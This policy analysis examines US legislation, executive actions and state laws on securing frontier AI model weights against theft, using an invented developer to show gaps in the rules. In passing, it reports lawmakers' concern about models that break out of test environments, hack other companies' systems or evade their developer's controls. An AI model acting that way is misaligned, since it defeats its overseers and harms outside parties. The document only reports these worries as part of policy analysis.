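The definition contains no figures, so any operation from RAND's OC3 to OC5 might count as "highly resourced", although the largest budgets in that range are a thousand times the smallest. The definition is also partly circular, because a group's ability to steal a model depends on how well the developer protects it. At Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, 40 engineers can read the weights unsupervised, so a criminal group with $500,000 for a bribe is capable of stealing them. If Larkfield made two people approve each access, the same group might no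 longer meet the definition. These flaws do little harm in an instruction to an intelligence agency, which can fill in the details from its own files, but in a law that fined companies they would leave Larkfield unsure which attackers it had to stop.

The bill is more precise about what a thief might take, covering algorithmic insights and model architectures as well as weights. Its list of methods includes insiders and the "exploitation of public interfaces", which could cover the distillation campaigns that US agencies warned about in 2026. However, an engineer who copied the weights without outside backing would probably not count as a highly resourced actor.

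The NSA's director would decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to cover. The playbook would identify weak points at developers and data centres, and the information that would help a thief most. It would also identify which levels of security, "if any", need substantial government involvement, and describe how a hypothetical project could build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. The words "if any" allow the NSA to conclude that companies can manage alone. Even if it concluded that they cannot, the bill says that this part of the playbook does not authorise or require any regulation.

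The NSA would consult developers and work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect models from nation-states, a description that fits RAND. The NSA would have 270 days to finish. The final report would include a public version and could have a classified annex, which would probably contain any precise description of the attacker. A developer without cleared staff might therefore receive the advice without learning which attackers it was meant to stop.

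Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office said in a press release, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), that the playbook would defend American technology "against our foreign adversaries". The bill's wording is broader and could cover a rich criminal group based anywhere.

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill, FedScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, the bill covers sabotage as well as theft and asks the NSA to recommend measures such as staff vetting and counterintelligence. The NSA would have a year to deliver its final report.

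Neither bill had become law on its own by early 2026. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed the House bill as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from January. AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) listed the Senate bill the same way, based on a copy from February. But the intelligence authorisation for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, appears to include a version of the playbook. That would require the NSA to write the guidance, but developers would not have to follow it.

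### Security terms for defence suppliers

Section 1513 of the same defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, could bind some developers through their contracts. It requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering and theft, and require stronger security where theft or tampering would do more harm. It is meant to build on NIST's standards and the department's existing certification programme for contractors.

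Congress left the department to decide how capable an attacker suppliers must be able to stop. The framework resembles a nuclear design basis threat in that respect.

But contract terms affect a developer only while it wants the contract. If the Pentagon's supply-chain designation keeps Anthropic out of defence work, the framework will not protect the weights of its Claude models, however much a foreign state wants them. The terms would also need to cover every server that holds the weights. If Larkfield ran a copy of its model for the Pentagon in a well-guarded facility, but its 40 engineers could still read the original at head office, a thief would go after the original.

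### Bills that would bind developers

On 18 September 2026 Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

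Despite its title, the bill is concerned with attackers who might use the model, and Mills describes no duty to prevent its theft. If the NSA found that Larkfield's model could help build a weapon, that would be a good reason to protect the weights better, but on the reported terms the review would not lead to a security requirement. The bill would also have the NSA judge companies that it is trying to help with their security.

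Three broader bills were under discussion by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explained that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and is separate from SAFE-AI, RAND's model statute. Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan is behind the latest version of the FRONTIER Act.

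| Bill | Who would check developers | Main requirement | Who could choose the attacker | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Meet government safety standards | The regulator, if its standards cover theft | Discussion draft, 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing a model | The regulator, if its approval depends on security | New Senate bill, 4 December 2026 |
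| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Undergo assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | The developer, subject to outside assessment | Revised House bill, 4 December 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Give the NSA access before release | No one, on the reported terms | No floor vote by 20 September 2026 |

A rule about release is a weak defence against theft because a thief can steal a model that has not been released. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and the regulator refuses to approve it. The weights are still on the developer's servers, and a foreign intelligence service might want them even more after learning that the US government considers the model too dangerous to release. The SAFE AI Act would go further by also having evaluators test a model before the developer used it internally, but the developer would already have had valuable weights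 to protect during training.

The SAFE AI Act's standards could fill this gap if the regulator used them to set security requirements, but the published outline gives little sign of whether the regulator would. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties without naming an attacker. Jacobs was worried about companies' own models, which "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Some defences against an escaping model also hinder a thief, but running a model in an isolated environment won't stop an engineer who has permission to enter it. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could add a security requirement before introducing the bill.

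Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but criticised the 18-month delay before most of it would take effect. If it became law on 1 January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028. That is about 20 months after Anthropic reported meeting its automated-research threshold, a level at which the company recommends defence against top-tier states. The delay would do less harm if the regulator announced early which attackers developers had to stop, so that developers could start slow work such as constructing shielded buildings.

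*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would leave more to developers. Its July 2026 text defines an assessment as a review of whether a very large developer's safety framework and governance are adequate. This goes further than Anthropic's current outside review of its procedures. Under the bill, an assessor could tell Larkfield that planning only for amateur thieves is inadequate for a model that can help build a weapon. But because assessors would have no federal standard to apply, another might approve the same plan.

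Other measures are less specific about security. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and require studies on the security of model weights and data centres, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The studies would not bind developers, but they could give a later regulator the evidence it needs to choose which attacker developers must stop. The House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, describes a bill that promotes "secure, resilient, and trustworthy" AI and coordination between government and industry, but it does not name an attacker.

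In September 2026, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* reported that senators were also discussing a general duty, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm. If the duty covered theft, it would have the usual weakness of requiring reasonable protection without specifying which attackers developers must stop. The secretary could fix this by publishing a minimum attacker category, but the reported proposal would not require it.

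### A hazard scale for models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy plan from November, would instead base a developer's security requirements on how hazardous its AI models are. NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would work with defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies to sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

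Under the plan, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check that safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have further duties, such as independent testing before deployment and disclosure of known risks. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could face civil liability. The plan is a proposal without statutory text, so it does not yet bind agencies or developers.

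The plan bases its scale on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that American health authorities use for dangerous germs. Both grade how much damage an escape could do. This works well for accidents, such as a virus leaking through a faulty seal, but the risk of theft also depends on who wants to steal something and what they are able to do to get it.

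Suppose Larkfield has two models, with invented figures for each. The first could help design a pathogen, and its theft would do 100 units of harm, but nobody outside the company knows it exists, so there is only a 1% chance that a capable attacker tries to steal it this year. The second is an excellent chip designer whose theft would do 20 units of harm, and there is a 60% chance that a foreign state tries to steal it this year. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, the expected harm is 0.5 units for the first model and 6 for the second. A hazard scale would give the first model stronger protection, although the second model's expected harm is 12 times as high.

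The example also shows why a regulator might still prefer a hazard scale. The 1% figure depends on a secret that could leak at any time, while the pathogen model's abilities stay the same. Agencies can test those abilities directly and publish the results without revealing what they know about foreign spies. They can also revise the hazard levels less often than a list of attackers, whose tools keep improving.

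Larkfield would not know what to build from the hazard levels alone. An examiner who has a criminal group in mind might be satisfied once no single engineer can copy the weights, while one thinking of an intelligence service would want to know who made the network equipment. Nuclear regulators deal with this by using a design basis threat for theft and sabotage alongside their rules on accidents. The agencies in the plan could similarly assign an attacker to each hazard level, as Google DeepMind does when it matches a model's abilities to RAND's security levels. The intelligence agencies would already be involved, so they could help choose the attackers.

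### What developers have asked for

Developers have also proposed federal rules, mostly about testing models. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, compared the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic issued that month. According to Khan (2026), OpenAI wanted a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluation was late. Anthropic wanted a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

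OpenAI's plan would also let developers black out parts of their public reports "to protect security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan objected that the company would write its own framework and report and then decide what to withhold. He suggested that the company file the complete version with a regulator. Larkfield has a good reason to hide the details of its defences from spies, but under a rule that relies on developers to name their attackers, it could use the same exception to hide that it plans only for amateurs.

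The security duties that OpenAI later called for would also cover inference providers, the companies that host and run models for others. This would help if a developer keeps its weights on another company's servers, because a thief can choose the least protected copy. Larkfield gains little by spending $300 million a year on security at its own buildings if a bribed technician could steal the same weights from its hosting company.

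In October 2026, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers leaked to the press. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised the terms Politico published. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

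That test would be hard to apply to poorly protected weights. If Larkfield's model could help build a biological weapon and a state had a 50% chance of stealing its weights within the year, the danger would be serious, but a regulator might struggle to show that it was imminent. Blocking the model's release would also leave the weights exposed to theft.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it was under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

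Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures directly requires companies to protect weights from theft, but a regulator could use its power over training to stop Larkfield from training a model that the company could not protect. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

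Microsoft also favours binding rules. In December, its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supported mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It said governments should draw on the industry's standards and expertise but keep authority over the requirements. That would be a substantial change for security, because Microsoft currently decides for itself which attackers its safety framework covers.

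Sacks's charge is relevant to security requirements because the choice of attacker affects which companies can afford to compete. If stopping an attacker costs $300 million a year, that is 15% of revenue for a company that earns $2 billion, but only 0.75% for one that earns $40 billion. The larger company might welcome a demanding rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to developers whose models would be dangerous if stolen, or by helping smaller companies pay for shared secure facilities.

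Large developers could also benefit from a weak rule. If they persuaded Congress to name only attackers they already stop, they would gain a government endorsement with almost no extra work. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute addressed this risk in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published in September. The coalition asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory standards, and complained that lawmakers could not tell whether companies were keeping their own security commitments. It also asked for mandatory independent audits, which would give the government some evidence of which attackers developers can already stop before it decides what more to require.

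## White House and federal agency action

A president can use export rules, executive orders and agency standards to act on developers' security without waiting for Congress. The executive branch has used all three since January 2025, but it has publicly described a particular strength of attacker only once, in a recommendation about data centres for military and intelligence work.

| Step | Attacker developers must stop | Who would check | Status |
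|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | None specified | Commerce Department | Withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The most capable states, for military and intelligence data centres | Left open | Recommendation |
| NIST control overlays, proposed August 2025 | None specified | The organisation using them | Voluntary for companies |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None | No security check. The NSA rates models' hacking ability | In force |
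| Export controls on two Claude models, June 2026 | None | Commerce Department | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Complete but unpublished |

### An export rule with security conditions

In its final days, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion", which governed the export of advanced AI chips and model weights. It covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could keep such weights in approved facilities abroad if the facilities met security conditions, which relied on existing federal lists of controls, especially FedRAMP's High baseline for government cloud services.

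The administration wanted to keep the weights from hostile states, but a list of controls does not specify how capable a state the facility must stop. The conditions also depended on where a copy was stored, so Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, would have had to meet them for a copy in a Malaysian data centre but not for the original in Virginia. As with security terms in a Pentagon contract, a thief could still have targeted the less protected copy.

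The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule's conditions therefore provide no evidence about whether such a rule would have prevented thefts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

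### The Action Plan and what developers asked for

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies, in July 2025. The plan called for data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This description is close to RAND's OC5, the category for top-priority operations by the strongest states. The plan also recommended that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write technical standards for these sites.

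The administration chose such a strong attacker because these data centres would handle some of the government's most sensitive data. But a model's stolen weights can be just as dangerous if the model has never processed a secret document. The plan recommended only that agencies help developers in general guard against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others", which could mean anyone from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service.

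Developers had sent the White House requests in March 2025. Anthropic asked for faster security clearances, closer work with intelligence agencies, and new cyber and physical security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models. It did not say which attacker those standards should stop. OpenAI focused on other requests, such as relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google complained that the diffusion rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. The companies had good reason to want help and common standards, but naming an attacker would have given the government a goal to judge the standards against.

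### NIST's control overlays

In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI. The overlays would cover using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The last is the most relevant to frontier developers.

Under NIST's standard method for choosing controls from the catalogue, an organisation first rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm a breach could do. Each rating comes with a set of controls. Larkfield could rate its weights as high impact and receive a long list of controls, but the rating would be the same whether criminals or a foreign state wanted the weights. The policy plan that would sort models into hazard levels has the same weakness.

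NIST has written requirements for a stronger attacker before. SP 800-172, its enhanced requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, is designed to protect against an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and well-resourced attacker who keeps trying. That term is much less exact than RAND's categories, but SP 800-172 shows that NIST can start with an attacker and choose controls to match, as the SL5 task force did with the same catalogue.

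NIST does not inspect companies, so a developer can ignore an overlay unless a law or contract requires it.

### What the June 2026 benchmark measures

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to do three things:

1. **Build a classified benchmark.** It tests how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
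2. **Set a threshold.** The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. **Design a voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The benchmark measures what a model can attack, so it does not show which attackers the model's developer can withstand. Suppose the NSA gives Larkfield's model 100 computer systems to break into, the model succeeds on 70, and the threshold is 60 (all invented figures). The model would be covered, but its score would be 70 whether every engineer at Larkfield could copy the weights or none could. A competitor's model that scored 40 would fall below the threshold even if the competitor kept the weights on an unprotected server.

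The threshold is also based only on cyber abilities. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking might not be covered, even though its theft could be at least as harmful.

The scores could still help someone decide which attacker a security requirement should make developers stop. A high score means that anyone who stole the model would gain a powerful hacking tool, which is a reason to guard it better. It also indicates what attackers will soon be able to do with similar models. Developers could strengthen their defences before such models became common, but only if they heard about the result. The order leaves it to the agencies to share assessments "as appropriate".

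### Security during the government's review

The order's opening section lists protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" as one of its aims, but no later section requires a developer to secure its weights. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This might deter some criminals, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence officer whom American police cannot arrest.

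Section 3 does mention cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions on the government's access to a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also described them as applying when the government gets access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, described them as protections for participating developers and predicted that agencies would work out the safeguards for model weights later.

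Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of these safeguards, citing people briefed on the finished framework. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would show who had done so. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, which makes limits on access more important. The reports do not name an attacker that these environments must stop.

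Such measures address only a small part of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 4% chance of stealing the weights from Larkfield in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing a copy held for the review. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights is about 5%, and perfect security during the review would reduce it to 4%. If reviewers use the model through Larkfield's servers, there may be no second copy.

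### A framework that companies had to memorise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. The White House completed the final version by its deadline at the start of August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials then showed it to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so staff have had to rely largely on memory.

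A covered model is reportedly a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that presents a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cited a person familiar with the briefing who said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. One of Axios's sources summed up the government's approach as "you know what I mean". The definition excludes models whose weights anyone can download. That makes sense for preventing theft, though weights that a developer plans to publish can still be stolen before their release.

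Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it complained that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents.

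In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The 30 records were a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order, and 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early. The messages run from June to September, so the government was clearing partners before it finished the framework. The index of records does not describe the framework's requirements, and no public document shows whether the framework sets conditions on a developer's own security.

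The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's August report that the benchmark and threshold were classified but the framework was not. The government may have classified the framework later.

### The case against secret criteria

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

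Chilson's distinction is useful for security requirements too. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which techniques worry the NSA most. Publishing the steps of the review would carry much less risk. The risk of publishing an attacker description falls somewhere in between. Officials could share the description confidentially with developers, as nuclear regulators do with a design basis threat, but a developer left out of the briefing could not plan for it.

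Fortune reported smaller developers' concerns that a few dominant firms are shaping American AI rules in private and that the framework could entrench "government-approved" closed models. If the framework contains security conditions, the companies that commented on the draft have had a head start in meeting them.

### How voluntary the framework is

Section 3 of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

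The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the framework is voluntary in name only. It described the export controls the administration imposed on Anthropic two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview as an implicit threat to other developers. The timing supports this reading but does not prove it, since OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. If the argument is right, a security condition in the framework could have considerable force without an act of Congress, but a developer would have trouble challenging it if officials described it as a request.

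### The export controls on Claude

The government did impose export controls, but they had little to do with protecting model weights from theft. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, which it considered minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

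The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department most likely used its power to tell a company privately that an export needs a licence because it may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this for chips, but Just Security called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June and reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the export controls after an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of exports reaching the wrong people. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had added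 filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. It also promised to give the government early access to models, share information about jailbreaks and conduct joint research. These promises concern how people use the models rather than how well Anthropic protects the weights.

A ban based on nationality is also a crude defence against insiders. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 of the 40 Larkfield engineers who can read the weights are foreign nationals, and that each of the 40 has a 2% chance of accepting a bribe. Removing the 15 would cut the chance that at least one engineer accepts from about 55% to 40%. A two-person rule would guard against any single bribed engineer and let Larkfield keep all its staff.

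Export licensing could still impose a security requirement. The diffusion rule would have attached security conditions to weights kept abroad, and the department could in principle require licensees to be able to stop a given category of attack, such as most OC4 operations. The June episode shows that it can act quickly. But if the department set such terms in private letters, each developer might have to meet a different standard, and outsiders could not tell whether the differences reflected the danger of the models or the company's relations with the administration. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

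## Cybersecurity duties in California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect model weights, and to follow it. None of the three laws specifies how capable an attacker the developer must stop. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer, but the governor vetoed it.

### The vetoed California bill

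SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access and misuse. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

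The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine methods such as hacking, physical entry and deception. NIST uses the same term in its enhanced requirements for contractors. The bill's definition contains no figures, so it fits both of RAND's categories for state operations, OC4 and OC5, and perhaps a ten-person crime syndicate in OC3. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, would have known that it had to plan for more than amateurs, but not whether it had to stop a top state attacker.

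The bill would therefore have imposed a duty of reasonable protection that required developers to take some account of sophisticated attackers. An independent auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, including this duty, every year from 2026, and so would have had to judge whether the defences suited such attackers.

### What the critics objected to

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. The message did not mention the security clause. He also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

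The objection about size also applies to theft, since a small model that is good at designing pathogens may be worth stealing. The objection about settings is weaker for theft, because a thief can use a stolen model differently from how the developer did.

Other critics did attack the security clause. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the bill's biggest flaw because no company can keep a patient adversary out of its network. The post also objected that developers would be held responsible for weaknesses in their suppliers' software, and that spies could reach a developer through the auditor the bill forced it to hire. People who replied pointed out that the bill required appropriate protections and did not penalise a developer merely because someone broke in. Their reading fits the text better, but the critic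 had a point about hindsight, because after a theft a court might find it hard to believe that the defences had been appropriate.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) listed the cybersecurity protections among several duties that it considered too expensive for start-ups. It also said that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. It did not argue that developers should be free to ignore foreign spies.

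In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) proposed instead that developers publish safety plans but that the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in" them. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty and publication. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that working out best practice still required original research, so officials might be wrong about what worked.

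Lawmakers then narrowed the bill, but in its August letter Anthropic still objected that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. That power would matter most for theft, because a court cannot recover stolen model weights.

### One phrase in three laws

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, said the new one turned developers' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 also resembles what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. Developers decide what goes into their frameworks, and the state can penalise them for failing to publish one, making false statements about it or not following it. They have 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had requested. SB 53 did not adopt Anthropic's proposal on liability after a catastrophe.

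According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how its cybersecurity protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The phrase "external parties" could cover anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service.

New York's RAISE Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required a safety protocol with reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Alston & Bird noted that this version also treated unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights as an event that developers might have to report. In early 2026 the legislature replaced that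 text with the current *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which uses California's security phrase word for word. Illinois used the same phrase in SB 315, which became law in July 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
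| Security duty | Have reasonable protections | Describe its practices and follow them | Describe its practices in detail and follow them | Describe its practices and follow them |
| Attackers mentioned | "Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" | The same | The same |
| When a developer must report stolen weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | Within 72 hours, on California's condition | Within 72 hours, on California's condition |
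| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
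| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

In all three states, the framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. The framework needs to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so the laws would not require Anthropic's framework to cover them.

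The word "unreleased" could narrow the duty further, because none of the laws defines it. It probably refers to weights that the developer has not published, since the companies used the word that way in their 2023 promise to the White House. But a developer could argue that it refers to the weights of models that customers cannot yet use. Under that reading, Larkfield's duty to protect its best model's weights would end the day it began selling access to the model, even though the weights on its servers would be just as valuable to a thief.

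A developer can also change which attackers its framework covers. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules would have allowed Anthropic's decision in 2025 to exclude more kinds of insider, which it published with its reasons.

### When a state steals the weights

Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws fully apply, Larkfield has a model above the threshold and $2 billion in annual revenue. Larkfield states in its published framework that it protects the model's weights from criminals and bribed employees, but not from foreign intelligence services. The company does everything it promised in the framework. A foreign intelligence service then gets in through doctored network equipment and copies the weights.

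Larkfield has probably broken none of the three laws, because it published a description of its approach and followed it. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign intelligence service is an external party, so a framework that excludes such services is incomplete. But the laws require Larkfield to describe its approach to external parties, and the statement "we do not defend against states" describes part of that approach. New York's law might require Larkfield to explain the exclusion in more detail.

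Larkfield would not violate the ban on false or misleading statements either, provided it was open about the exclusion. It might if it told the public that its weights were safe from theft while redacting the passage about states. All three laws allow redactions necessary for cybersecurity, but the developer has to say what kind of information it removed and why. They also excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

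Larkfield might not even have to report the theft. Stealing weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured as a result, or if the theft leads to a catastrophe. If the foreign service copied the weights in March and used them in November for a cyberattack that killed hospital patients, Larkfield's duty to report would not begin before November, and then only after Larkfield learned that the attackers had used its model. Meanwhile, another developer with the same doctored equipment might not hear about the theft.

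Under SB 1047, by contrast, Larkfield would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Larkfield would also have had to explain why it was appropriate to ignore nation-state attackers, since the bill told developers to consider advanced persistent threats. It might still have won, for example by showing that its model would be of little use to a nation-state.

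In a variation of this example, Larkfield's framework promised that two people would approve every access to the weights, but Larkfield let one engineer in alone, and the foreign service had recruited that engineer. Larkfield would then have failed to follow its own framework and could owe $1 million in each state, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. A court could impose a larger penalty if it counted each unapproved access as a separate violation. For three violations, the maximum would be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, or $17 million altogether. By comparison, Larkfield in the earlier example would have needed about $200 million a year in extra incentives to buy the security that society wanted.

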